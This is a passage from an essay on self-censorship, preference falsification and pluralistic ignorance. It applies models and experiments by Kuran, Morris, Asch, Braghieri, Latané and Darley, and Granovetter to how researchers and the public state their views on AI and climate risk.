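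It is also hard to prove that restraint caused the underestimates. A model that lacks some of the physics of ice can give a low figure even if its builders are willing to publish an alarming one. Separating the two explanations would require knowing what the scientists privately expected when they published. The ice-sheet omission comes closest to showing a gap between what scientists expected and what they published, since the authors knew about a danger that their headline range excluded.

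### Piper's readers and Ball's laws

Kelsey Piper came to regret telling her family more about Covid than she told her readers. One critic recalled that in early 2020 she was making serious preparations at home for a pandemic while stressing uncertainty in her articles and telling readers not to panic. The critic thought her coverage was still far better than other journalists', but that she could have reported the official advice and then added her own opinion, with a warning that she couldn't fully justify it.

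A reader of this criticism objected that Covid was a terrible example. Plenty of commentators shared their hunches, including that warm weather would end the pandemic and that ivermectin would protect people, and some people who believed them died. Piper's hunch is memorable partly because it was right. The reader also admitted telling people, when the first reports came out, that the disease probably wouldn't become a pandemic. A fair test of whether journalists should publish their hunches would have to count all of these cases.

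Rob Wiblin questioned Dean Ball's practice of betting on forecasts that he wouldn't base policy advice on. Wiblin compared Ball to a doctor who recommends extra tests that he would skip in the patient's place. Many patients would rather hear what the doctor would do.

Ball replied that even as "emperor of the world" he would hold back from some measures he suspects may be necessary. He also thought asset prices are easier to predict than what happens when AI agents start acting throughout society. Wiblin asked whether he was worried about being wrong or about forcing his opinions on people, and Ball said both.

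### When a higher standard makes sense

Simple arithmetic supports part of Ball's position. Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not a disaster happens, and prevents a loss of L if it does. If the disaster has probability p, the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, which means p is greater than C/L. A family that can spend $100 on supplies to avoid a $2,000 loss should do so if the probability is above 5%. A city that would lose $50 million by closing its schools, and save $100 million if a pandemic came, should wait until the probability is above 50%.

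Somebody who thinks a pandemic is 30% likely should stock up on food and oppose closing the schools for now. Both decisions follow from the same estimate, so they aren't hypocritical. Ball can likewise bet on a forecast without wanting laws based on it.

But the arithmetic is a standard for deciding how to act, and Piper's readers had to decide that too. Most of them faced roughly the same costs as her family. If 30% was enough for her to buy supplies, it was probably enough for them, but they could only make that decision if somebody gave them the estimate. The same goes for Ball's readers who are choosing a career or an investment.

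Publishing is an action too, though, and it can do harm that a family conversation doesn't. One family buying masks doesn't affect the supply, but a million readers buying them in the same week could leave hospitals short. Piper's relatives can ask how sure she is and hear when she changes her mind, whereas an article may keep circulating after she has. A false alarm may also make readers ignore the next warning. These risks are a good reason for a journalist to word the advice carefully, for instance by suggesting extra food and asking readers to leave the masks for nurses, but a weaker reason to keep quiet about the probability.

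The case for restraint is stronger when listeners are likely to act on a hunch as if it were an established finding. An official might put a White House adviser's guess into a regulation that thousands of companies would have to obey. Tetlock's experiments also suggest that speakers benefit from asking how they would defend an estimate to a well-informed stranger before they settle on it. If they ask only afterwards, they will probably just collect arguments for what they already think.

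A high standard of evidence does the most damage when speakers apply it in only one direction. "There's no need to panic" was a forecast in early 2020, and it needed evidence as much as a warning did. A company executive can truthfully say that nobody has proved that AI will escape human control, and a campaigner can truthfully say that nobody has proved that it won't. Listeners may conclude from the executive's statement that the risk is tiny, or from the campaigner's that disaster is likely, although neither speaker has given an estimate. A legislator could ask both speakers for their estimates and ask what they are doing about the risk in their own lives.

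## How fear of attack changes stated views

Asking speakers for their estimates works only if they are willing to give them. A researcher may have a good case for a one-in-five estimate of a risk and still keep it from a legislator, because a colleague who said something similar last year is still mocked at conferences. People who expect to have to justify their views look for ones they can defend, but people who expect an attack may drop even a view they could have defended well.

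### Kuran's three kinds of utility

Timur Kuran modelled this choice in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), his book about preference falsification. He defines a private preference as what a person would express without social pressure, and a public preference as what the person conveys to others (definitions reprinted by Econlib).

Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, explains Kuran's model with a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose 0 means no legal limits on AI and 100 means a complete ban. A researcher privately wants 70 but works among people who think best of someone who says 30. Three kinds of utility, or satisfaction, depend on what the researcher says. Intrinsic utility comes from the resulting policy and would be highest if the law ended up at 70. Reputational utility comes from how other people treat the speaker and is highest for saying 30. Expressive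 utility comes from saying what one really thinks and is highest for saying 70. The researcher picks the statement with the highest total utility.

In a national debate, one voice among millions hardly affects the law, so intrinsic utility makes little difference and the researcher mostly trades honesty against reputation. Suppose the utility from each falls with the square of the distance from its ideal statement. If the researcher cares about both equally, the best statement is 50. If reputation matters three times as much as honesty, it is 40. On a panel of five advisers, the researcher's opinion might decide the outcome, so intrinsic utility matters again.

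Kuran included expressive utility in his model because some people oppose popular policies even when they know they are powerless and that speaking out will damage their reputation. In a passage that appears in *Quick Take*, a Substack post about preference falsification, he says that such people get satisfaction from displaying integrity, which they lose if they hide their views. Kuran also used the model to explain why public opinion sometimes changes suddenly.

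Rasmusen liked the book but thought Kuran took the three utilities too much for granted. Many people don't want to express themselves. Others adopt a group's opinion because they trust its judgment, much as diners in a Korean restaurant might let one person order for the table. If the researcher joins an AI company and moves from 70 to 50, they may be protecting their reputation, or they may have learned something from new colleagues. Only the first would be preference falsification, and a reader can't tell which it is from the statement alone.

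Kuran's term strictly applies to preferences, such as how much regulation someone wants, whereas "one in five" is a belief. But the same trade-off applies to both, because a person can enjoy stating an honest estimate and also suffer for it.

### When silence pays

Often people decide only whether to speak at all. Suppose speaking is worth 3 to the researcher, counting the satisfaction of honesty and any good it might do, and an attack would take away 10. Staying silent is worth 0. If the chance of an attack is *q*, speaking is worth 3 − 10*q* on average, which is better than silence only when the chance is below 30%. At 20%, for example, speaking is worth 1, so the researcher speaks, and at 40% it is worth −1, so the researcher keeps quiet.

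A researcher has reason to stay silent when the chance of an attack is greater than the value of speaking divided by the harm an attack would do. If speaking is worth 3 and an attack could end the researcher's career, a harm of 100, then a chance of just over 3% is enough for silence. A visitor to such a workplace might see nobody punished for their opinions and conclude that people there feel free to speak, when in fact they are keeping quiet about the opinions that would be punished. The people who do speak will tend to be those with little to lose, such as the retired, and those who care most about the subject, so they may not be typical of their colleagues.

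The chance of an attack also depends on what the audience wants. *Cancel Culture and Social Learning* (Marinovic, Cianciaruso and Guttman, 2022) models speakers whose listeners can attack them for challenging accepted beliefs. In the model, neither attacks nor self-censorship occurs unless a listener might benefit directly from attacking. A legislator asking how dangerous AI is would have this motive if they wanted a clip for the evening news, but not if they only wanted to know the answer.

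### How a true warning can make a speaker look biased

Honesty can hurt a speaker even when listeners aren't cruel or intolerant. *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (Loury, 1994) starts from the fact that listeners can't observe a speaker's values directly, so they have to infer them from what the speaker says and from who else says the same thing.

One of Loury's examples is a part of south Florida where everyone hates Fidel Castro. Anyone there who suggests even studying normal relations with Cuba in effect shows that they don't care what their neighbours think of them. People who share the community's values mostly do care, so they keep quiet even if they privately agree with the suggestion. The people who make it are therefore mainly those who don't share those values, so the neighbours' suspicion of them is reasonable. In a later essay, *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the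 Conditions of Public Reason*, Loury wrote that a candid speaker risks "not only being refuted but being classified."

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) presents a mathematical model in which a decision maker relies on a better-informed adviser. The adviser may share the decision maker's goals, or may be biased and always push in the same direction. Morris gives the example of a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. Racists oppose affirmative action too, so if she says what she thinks, the policymaker will consider her more likely to be racist. She may therefore recommend a policy she believes is mistaken. Even without vanity or ambition, she can have enough reason to lie, because a policymaker who distrusts her would disregard her good advice on later questions.

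The same thing can happen with advice about AI. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be high or low. Of the advisers, 80% are honest and can tell which it is, and 20% are alarmists who report high risk whatever they see. In 100 consultations, honest advisers will report high risk 40 times and low risk 40 times, while alarmists will report high risk 20 times. Of the 60 reports of high risk, 20 come from alarmists. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

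P(alarmist | "high") = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33%

When an honest adviser says "high", listeners therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the adviser is an alarmist from 20% to 33%. If the adviser says "low", they drop that estimate to zero, because alarmists never say "low".

Being proved right only partly repairs the damage to an adviser's reputation. In Morris's model, advisers have imperfect information. If honest advisers read the evidence correctly three-quarters of the time, then in the 50 cases where the risk is high, 30 honest advisers and all 10 alarmists will say so. A quarter of those who warned correctly are therefore alarmists, compared with 20% of advisers originally. Someone who warns about human extinction has even less chance of being vindicated.

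### What listeners lose

Suppose that half of the honest advisers who see high risk report low risk to protect themselves, while the alarmists still report high risk. Listeners then learn much less from either report.

| | All honest advisers tell the truth | Half of those who see high risk say "low" |
|---|---|---|
| "High" reports in 100 consultations | 60 | 40 |
| Chance that someone who says "high" is an alarmist | 33% | 50% |
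| Chance that the risk is high after a "high" report | 83% | 75% |
| Chance that the risk is high after a "low" report | 0% | 33% |
| Average squared error of the listener's estimate | 0.08 | 0.21 |

The meaning of "low" changes most. It used to be completely reliable, but now a third of the people who say it have seen evidence of high risk. Morris also judged decisions by squared error, which gives large mistakes more weight than small ones. A listener who ignored the advice and always guessed 50% would average a squared error of 0.25. Advice reduces that error by two-thirds when all advisers are truthful, but by only a sixth when half of the honest warnings are missing.

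Honest advisers who still say "high" are also under more pressure to switch, because half of the people giving that answer are now alarmists. If they all switched, only alarmists would say "high", and listeners would learn nothing about the risk from either answer. Advice becomes less informative as honest advisers try harder to distinguish themselves from biased ones, and Morris proved that it conveys no information at all when advisers care enough about their future influence.

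Listeners who know how often advisers hold back will not underestimate the risk on average. After the change, they hear "high" 40% of the time and put the chance of high risk at 75%. They hear "low" the other 60% of the time and put the chance at 33%, so their average estimate is the correct 50%. Morris showed that, in general, advisers' worries about their reputation reduce the information listeners get without biasing their average belief. Listeners who kept treating every "low" as truthful would instead put the risk at 33% on average.

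Suspicion of biased advisers also has benefits. In Morris's model, a biased adviser may sometimes tell the truth to protect their reputation, and listeners gradually learn whom to trust. These gains can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest warnings, so it does not follow that a legislator should never ask whether an adviser is biased.

The model also assumes that everyone knows which way a biased adviser leans. But in the AI debate, a listener may suspect one speaker of being an alarmist and another of protecting an investment. Morris found that if biased advisers lean both ways and there are only two possible reports, honest advisers can safely tell the truth. With a wider range of possible reports, he expected answers to cluster in the middle. A researcher who tells a journalist that experts disagree and that the risk deserves more study is choosing an answer that neither alarmists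 nor industry apologists would give.

Evidence that other people can check also helps. Morris pointed out that if advisers could later prove what they had seen, concern for their reputation could keep them honest. His model applies to expert judgment that nobody can fully write down, which fairly describes much of the researcher's 20%.

### Asch's lines

Experiments show that people will say things in front of a group that they would not say alone, even about something trivial. Asch (1952) had groups of eight say aloud which of three lines was the same length as a given line. Seven of the eight were working with him, and in some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The errors were large, and people who judged the lines without a group made almost no mistakes. Yet *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that on average about 35% of the real participants went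 along with the group.

Asch also had participants hear the group's answers but write their own in private. Errors then fell to 12.5%, according to Knowt's *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, a set of student notes on Asch's 1956 report. If those notes are right, nearly two-thirds of the errors came from reluctance to disagree aloud. The rest may have come from real doubt. Some people who gave in had decided that the majority saw the lines better than they did, while others knew the majority was wrong but couldn't face being the odd one out.

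*Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005) combined 125 studies that used Asch's task and found an average effect of 0.89 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call an effect above 0.8 large. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Peter Smith, 1996), an earlier analysis of 133 studies from 17 countries, found more conformity in countries whose cultures put the group ahead of the individual. It also found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s.

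The combined studies give weaker support to the idea that people answer more honestly in private. Only 15 of Bond's 125 studies used private answers, and the effect of privacy depended on group size and on whether people met face to face. For people facing a majority in person, Bond's statistical model predicts less conformity in private than in public when the majority is eight, as expected, but more when it is three. That odd result may be due to chance, since so few studies used private answers, but it means that Asch's drop to 12.5% shouldn't serve as a general estimate of how much people hide.

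Judging lines also differs from judging risks because anyone can see which line matches. Someone who picks the wrong line is usually saying something they know to be false, whereas a researcher can sincerely move towards colleagues' estimates of AI risk. Franzen and Mader tested opinions as well as lines, and found a conformity rate of 38% on political statements and an error rate of 33% on the lines, much like Asch's. When they paid people for correct answers about the lines, errors fell to 25%, so a modest reward for accuracy only partly offset the pressure to conform.

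### The spiral of silence

Asch's participants had to give an answer, but in ordinary life people can say nothing. In 1974 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that this silence makes unpopular opinions look even less popular than they are. In her theory, people track which opinions are gaining support and fear isolation if they hold one that is losing it. Those who feel outnumbered go quiet, so others who share their view hear it less often and feel more outnumbered too. She called this the spiral of silence and tested it by asking people whether they would discuss a controversial subject with a stranger on a long train journey.

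In a 2018 meta-analysis of 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants, Jörg Matthes and colleagues found that people were more willing to speak when they thought others agreed with them. The correlation was weak, at about 0.10, so differences in perceived support would account for about 1% of the differences in willingness to speak.

The effect was largest when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues they had direct experience of. This fits the idea that people weigh the possible harm before speaking, since a quarrel with a sister may last for years and do more harm than a stranger on a train could. It also suggests that the researcher might find it harder to disagree with close colleagues than with a hostile journalist.

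### Students' public and private answers

The most direct measurement of a gap between public and private opinions comes from an experiment at two Californian universities with mostly liberal students. *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2024) reports three rounds of the experiment, run in 2019, 2022 and 2023 with 1,699 students in all. The students rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 0 to 10. Some statements were about topics that were sensitive on campus, such as whether the government should pay reparations for slavery. Others, on topics such as school uniforms and import tariffs, were included for comparison.

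Braghieri promised half of the students that their answers would stay anonymous. He told the rest that about 200 other students would see their individual answers, and that they didn't need to give their names because the university's laboratory already had them. He never passed on any names, since the wording only had to make students wonder whether he would.

Students who thought others might identify them gave only slightly more socially acceptable answers on the sensitive subjects, with an average shift of about 0.13 standard deviations. The shifts for individual statements ranged from 0.11 points on illegal immigration to 0.33 points on racial microaggressions, according to Braghieri's online appendix. Answers to the comparison statements did not shift meaningfully. In Braghieri's 2021 working paper, which covers only the first round, the shift on the sensitive subjects was larger, at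 0.24 standard deviations, or about half a point.

In the first round, the shift was larger among moderate and conservative students than among liberal students, whose private opinions were already close to the acceptable ones. The gap between the two groups was about one and a half times as wide in private as in public, so students seemed to agree with each other more than they did.

Braghieri then asked how much a listener could learn from the answers. He couldn't observe students' actual views directly, so he checked how well their answers predicted other facts about them. In the 2023 round, students also chose whether to donate to Athlete Ally, which campaigns to include transgender women in women's sports. Given one student who donated and one who didn't, someone using the private answers about transgender athletes could pick out the donor 83% of the time, compared with 73% using the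 public answers and 50% by guessing.

Orlando reports in *Political Opinions Under Pressure* that, on a broader measure, public statements were 30 to 50% less informative than private ones. That figure is for a listener who knows exactly how students distort their answers. Braghieri also asked 656 other students to guess what their peers privately thought. Unless he drew their attention to social pressure, they tended to take the public answers at face value.

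### How a small shift can hide a large loss

Opinions shifted by an average of an eighth of a standard deviation, yet the statements lost a third or more of their information. The average doesn't show whether everyone moved a little or a few people moved a lot, and that difference matters a great deal to a listener.

If 50 students privately answer 4, another 50 privately answer 8, and all of them add 0.28 points in public, they will say 4.28 and 8.28. A listener who knows about this shift can subtract 0.28 and recover every private answer.

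Now suppose that 93 students tell the truth and the other 7, who privately think 4, say 8. The average again rises by 0.28 points (0.14 standard deviations). But 57 students now say 8, and the listener can't tell which 7 of them don't mean it. Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, is 0.69 bits, 31% below the 1 bit it would be if answers always revealed the private opinion. Braghieri calls this scrambling. It happens because people differ in how much they care about their image, so sincere and insincere speakers say the same thing.

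An average can therefore be fairly trustworthy even when individual statements are not. If 7 in 100 AI researchers gave a reassuring answer they didn't believe, a survey of the whole field would be only slightly off. A legislator who invited only one researcher to testify would have much more reason to worry, because that researcher could be one of the 7.

### What the experiments miss

Braghieri and Asch made everyone answer, so they couldn't measure what happens when people choose whether to speak. Suppose 50 of 100 researchers privately think the risk is serious, and 30 of those 50 refuse interviews. A journalist who talks to the other 70 will find 20 who are worried, or 29% instead of 50%. If all 70 answer honestly, their public and private answers will match, but the journalist's readers will still greatly underestimate how many researchers are worried.

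Silence can also remove moderate views from a debate. Loury compared this to Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives out good because people spend the bad coins and hoard the valuable ones. Moderates who fear being mistaken for zealots keep their opinions to themselves, and the public argument becomes more polarised than the population. A researcher who thinks the risk is 20% might avoid a television debate because the other guests are certain of either doom or safety.

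The stakes in these experiments were also low. Asch's participants could leave and never see the others again, and Braghieri's students risked some disapproval from classmates. Neither group risked losing a job, as AI company staff might, along with facing legal and financial pressure. Greater risks could widen the gap between public and private views, but people may also have stronger reasons to speak. A researcher who believes a warning could save lives has a better reason to take the risk than a student with an opinion about Halloween costumes. Scaling up the 0.13 standard deviations therefore wouldn't give a reliable estimate of the gap inside a company.

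People may not answer honestly even when they are promised anonymity. If some students in Braghieri's study doubted the promise, they may have softened their private answers too, and the true gap between public and private views would be larger than the one he measured.

Asking people directly about self-censorship produces much higher numbers. An Econlib article describes confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, in which 88% said they had pretended to be more progressive than they were to succeed socially or academically. That is compatible with a small average shift, because a student who had pretended only once would still have to say yes. One reader of the article couldn't find the original study and thought the interviewers had a clear point of view, and another asked whether the 88% might itself be a result of preference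 falsification.

### When a group rewards alarm

In these models, the attack can come from people who think the risk is high as well as from people who think it is low. In Kuran's model, the researcher who privately wants 70 states a lower position because colleagues prefer 30, and the same calculation leads a person who privately wants 30 to state a higher one among colleagues who prefer 70.

The signalling argument also applies in reverse. Suppose an AI safety group believes that 20% of advisers are industry apologists who report low risk whatever they see. By the same calculation as before, when an adviser honestly reports low risk, the group's estimate of the chance that the adviser is an apologist rises from 20% to 33%. A report of high risk would reduce it to zero. Honest sceptics in the group therefore have a reason to inflate their estimates or say nothing.

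Golman, who models social norms about beliefs, explains the pressure in terms of esteem. People treat opinions as signs of a person's values, so a speaker can win approval by voicing the opinion the group associates with good values. If a group sees worry about extinction as a sign of caring about humanity, a low estimate of the risk may sound callous even when it is well argued. A high estimate may sound disloyal in a company that prides itself on optimism.

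People can also exaggerate for tactical reasons, though this does some damage to their reputation. Rasmusen thought Kuran had neglected this. Suppose a panel of five sets policy at the average of its members' proposals, on the scale where 100 is a complete ban on AI. Four members propose 20 and the fifth wants the result to be 30. An honest proposal of 30 would make the average 22, but a proposal of 70 would make it 30. A member who wanted 16 would have the same reason to propose 0. A listener who took either proposal as a sincere opinion would think the panel far more divided than it was.

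The experiments support the idea that social pressure can push stated views in either direction, though none of them concerned AI. Tetlock's participants shifted their stated views towards those of their listeners, whether liberal or conservative, and Braghieri's students shifted theirs towards whatever their campus found acceptable. The same speaker can therefore overstate a risk to one audience and understate it to another. The researcher might tell a safety workshop that the risk is 30% and a meeting of investors that it is under 5%, while privately thinking it is 20%.

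## How people misjudge each other's views, and how silence ends

When a researcher at a safety workshop says the risk is 30% but privately believes it is 20%, the others hear only the higher number. A newcomer who thinks the risk is 10% may conclude that everyone else is far more worried, and say nothing. That silence gives the researcher no reason to doubt that the others expect a high number. Among investors, the same process can make everyone look calmer than they are. People infer what others think from what they say and do, so when members of a group adjust their stated views or stay quiet, the group can misjudge what its own members believe.

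### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested how people interpret each other's calm when something might be wrong. While students filled in questionnaires in a small room, the researchers released white smoke through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror. The smoke thickened until it filled the room, according to the online psychology textbook of CNM, a community college in New Mexico.

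Some students were alone. Others sat with two actors who, according to a Macmillan textbook, glanced up at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires. In the last condition, all three people in the room were real participants.

| Who was in the room | How often somebody reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One participant alone | 75% (18 of 24 people) |
| One participant and two calm actors | 10% (1 of 10 people) |
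| Three participants | 38% (3 of 8 groups) |

If each person had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke regardless of company, at least one person in a group of three would report it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). The actual groups reported it much less often. Each participant was probably hiding some unease while looking at two other people doing the same.

Students who hadn't reported the smoke later told the psychologists they had decided it wasn't a fire. They suggested it was steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. So the others' calm seems to have changed what they believed as well as what they did, although some may have made up their explanation afterwards to excuse themselves.

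Groups can also fail to act for reasons other than misreading each other. In another of Darley and Latané's experiments, participants sat in separate rooms and heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Macmillan's textbook reports that 85% of those who thought nobody else was listening got up to help within a minute. Only 31% of those who thought four others were listening tried to help before the seizure ended. They couldn't see the other listeners, so they weren't misled by how calm the others looked. They may have assumed that somebody else would deal with it, as may the students in the smoky room.

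### A fire alarm for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, since most alarms are false. People leave anyway because the alarm makes leaving socially acceptable. In the passage reproduced in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, he says everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody loses face by walking out.

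In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no equivalent of a fire alarm, which lets people react to danger without embarrassment. People would never agree in advance on an event that meant AGI was close, and even those building it might not see it coming. He cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, two years before the brothers flew.

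The prediction about agreement has held up fairly well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists tasks that people once proposed as signs that AGI was imminent, including chess, Go, the Turing test, driving and making art. AI systems went on to do all of them without producing that agreement. The page's example of a possible future alarm was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, if people widely agreed beforehand on what it would mean. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, and people still argued about how close AGI was. But some people were right to ignore the earlier signs. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 couldn't do anything else, so its win was no reason for alarm.

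The Wright example is weaker support than it looks, because Yudkowsky chose it because the expert was wrong. Other experts have spent decades expecting breakthroughs that haven't come, such as commercial fusion power.

The comparison with the smoky room is most convincing as a warning that people who face the same ambiguous signs can reassure each other by accident. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore calm colleagues. Latané and Darley had told their actors to stay calm, so the actors' calm contained no information about the smoke, but an AI researcher's colleagues may be calm because they have studied the arguments and found them unconvincing. The experiment also included lone participants to show what people did without company. There is no such baseline for AI, because hardly anyone forms an opinion about it alone. Finally, people who hear a fire alarm agree on what to do next,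 but if everybody agreed that AGI was two years away, some would want to stop development and others would want to build it first.

### Pluralistic ignorance

In the groups of three, each person may have been uneasy while believing that the other two weren't. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people in a group privately hold a view and wrongly think that most others don't.

Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) measured this kind of misjudgment among students at Princeton University. The students rated how comfortable they and the average student were with drinking habits on campus, on a scale from 1 to 11. They put themselves at 5.3 on average and the average student at 7.1. Since they were describing each other, the two averages could not both be right. The same gap appeared when students compared themselves with their friends, whom they presumably knew well.

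The mistake may have had consequences. Over a semester, male students' attitudes moved towards what they wrongly believed was the norm, while female students' attitudes didn't. Students who felt more out of step with the campus on alcohol also felt more alienated from it, although they differed from other students much less than they thought. Prentice and Miller's ratings could not entirely rule out that some of the measured gap came from students understating their own comfort to seem responsible.

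People who keep a view to themselves know why they are silent but have to guess why others are. A student who is uncomfortable with the drinking at a party, for example, sees other students holding drinks but can't see whether they are uncomfortable too. A wrong guess can start the spiral of silence that Noelle-Neumann described. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao (2025) surveyed members of Reddit communities and found that 72% of those who thought they were in the minority stayed silent. Fear can't explain all of that silence, because many Reddit users rarely post about anything.

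### Guesses about climate change

The best evidence of this kind about a global risk concerns climate change. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults what percentage of the country held each of five opinions. They compared the guesses with Yale University polls from the same year that described the policies in the same words.

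| Opinion | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| For a carbon tax that pays for cuts in other taxes | 67% | 37% |
| For wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| For 100% renewable electricity by 2035 | 66% | 40% |
| For a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Between 79% and 88% of people guessed too low, depending on the question. On average, Democrats, Republicans and independents each put support below half. Education made almost no difference, since people with a doctorate missed by 27 percentage points and people who hadn't finished high school by 28. People judged their own state no more accurately than the whole country.

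Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap across 125 countries. IZA's *Global Climate Change Survey*, which hosts the data, reports close to 130,000 interviews in countries with 92% of the world's population. According to Our World in Data, 69% of people said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but on average they guessed that only 43% of others in their country would. The average guess was too low in every country.

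The 69% may itself be too high. Saying yes to an interviewer doesn't commit anyone to paying, and respondents who guessed 43% may have been thinking about how many people would really pay. If so, their guess could be closer to the truth than the survey result. People may also tell pollsters what they think is acceptable. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* used list experiments in Germany and the United States to test for this. In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half of them see a list with a sensitive statement added. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with that statement, without anyone having to admit it. As the paper's title suggests, ordinary polls may miss some sceptics, but they would have to miss a great many to explain a gap of more than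 20 points.

### The pull towards the middle

Some of the gap may come from how people estimate percentages in general, rather than from anything about climate change or silence. People tend to overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones, probably because those who are unsure guess near the middle of the scale. If the true share is 80%, there is also far more room to guess too low than too high.

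In a simple version of this objection, people start from 50% and move only part of the way towards the truth:

guess = 50 + *w* × (truth − 50), where *w* is between 0 and 1

With a true share of 80% and *w* at 0.4, the average guess is 62%. People then seem to badly underestimate each other, when they are only uncertain. But if the truth is above 50%, no value of *w* between 0 and 1 produces a guess below 50%. The American guesses averaged between 37% and 43%, so something else must have lowered them. Sparkman and colleagues noticed that the answers clustered around 50% and 25%, but not around 75%, which would have been much more accurate. People who answered 25% weren't just choosing the middle of the scale.

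The objection is stronger against *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries. Participants estimated the percentage of people in each of five groups, two of which believed that people cause climate change at least partly. The estimates had to add up to 100%, so someone with no idea might give each group 20%, which makes 40% believers in total. In Brazil, 88% were believers and the average guess was about 67%, so uncertainty alone could account for the whole difference. It can't account for the answers in China, where only 23% of people thought that climate change was mainly caused by humans but participants guessed about 40%, double the 20% that an even split would give that group.

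People also project their own opinions onto others. In Sparkman and colleagues' data, very conservative Americans misjudged public support by 33 points on average, and very liberal ones by 22. Projection can't be the whole explanation, because it would make the two-thirds who support a policy guess too high. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) attributes the low guesses to projection combined with a systematic downward bias.

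A low guess about how many others agree will affect a person's decision to speak up, whatever the reason for the guess. The reason matters more to anyone trying to correct the mistake. Someone who firmly believes that their neighbours disagree might act differently on learning the truth, but someone who picked 40% because they had to give a number in a survey may have had no belief to correct.

### What people think others think about AI

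Many polls measure what people themselves think about AI. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of American adults supported making AI companies disclose the results of safety tests, and 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. In a 2026 survey of how people see two politicians, rather than each other, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked how Kamala Harris would have handled various issues compared with Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said "about the same", compared with 7% and 6% on immigration.

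No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked people to estimate what share of others worry about AI or want it regulated, so we can't tell whether the 80% know they are a majority. The closest recent work may be *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (2026), which argues that correcting people's misperceptions of how many others care about future generations could strengthen support for long-term policies.

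In an older survey of specialists, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) asked roughly 125 researchers who work on making AI do what people intend whether they agreed with various statements, and how far they thought their community agreed. Most did not expect AGI within five years but wrongly thought their colleagues generally did. They also wrongly predicted that colleagues would see making AI safer and making it more capable as incompatible. But they judged accurately which lines of research their colleagues found promising.

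People in this group overestimated how urgent the others thought the problem was. Anyone who privately expected AGI in fifteen years could have felt like an outlier despite being in the majority. Nearly all the participants came from a post on LessWrong, so they may not represent the community each of them had in mind, and opinions about timing may have changed in the more than two years since. The survey is still a useful check on the assumption that people must be more worried about AI in private than in public.

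### Thresholds

A group can stay quiet for years and then change quickly. Suppose the researcher will speak only if the chance of an attack is below 30%. That chance is 50% if nobody else has spoken, and it falls by 5 points for each person who has. The researcher will speak once five others have. A colleague with twice as much to lose from an attack waits for eight. A retired colleague with half as much to lose speaks first.

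In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person does. He imagined 100 people in a square who might riot, but they could equally be 100 researchers who might speak up.

Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 speaks even if no one else has. The person with threshold 1 then speaks because one person has spoken, the person with threshold 2 speaks because two have, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

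If a single threshold changes from 1 to 2, the person with threshold 0 still speaks, but nobody is willing to be second, so the other 99 stay silent. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter pointed out that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker, though the two crowds are almost identical.

The example looks contrived because each person's threshold is met only if the person before them speaks, so Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve. At each step, everyone whose threshold has been met speaks, and the process stops when no one new joins in. If the average threshold among 100 people is 25 and the standard deviation is 12, about 4 people end up speaking. With a standard deviation of 13, practically everyone does. The average threshold is the same in both groups, but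 the second has slightly more people willing to speak early.

A survey of private opinion would not distinguish between these two groups. All 100 researchers might be worried in both, while their willingness to speak up before others do depends on their mortgages, temperaments and employers.

### Why 1989 surprised people

Kuran used thresholds to explain the revolutions of 1989, when communist governments across Eastern Europe fell within months. In his account, many people had privately opposed these governments for years while publicly supporting them. He borrowed an example from the Czech playwright Václav Havel, in which a greengrocer puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" among the onions and carrots. The greengrocer doesn't care about the slogan and wants to be left alone, but passersby see one more shop that seems to support the regime.

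Signs that the Soviet Union would no longer send troops made protest less dangerous, which lowered everyone's threshold for joining. In Leipzig, East Germany, about 70,000 people marched on 9 October 1989, and the crowds grew to several times that size in the following weeks. Each march made the next one safer to join and showed people who had stayed home how many others were unhappy. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

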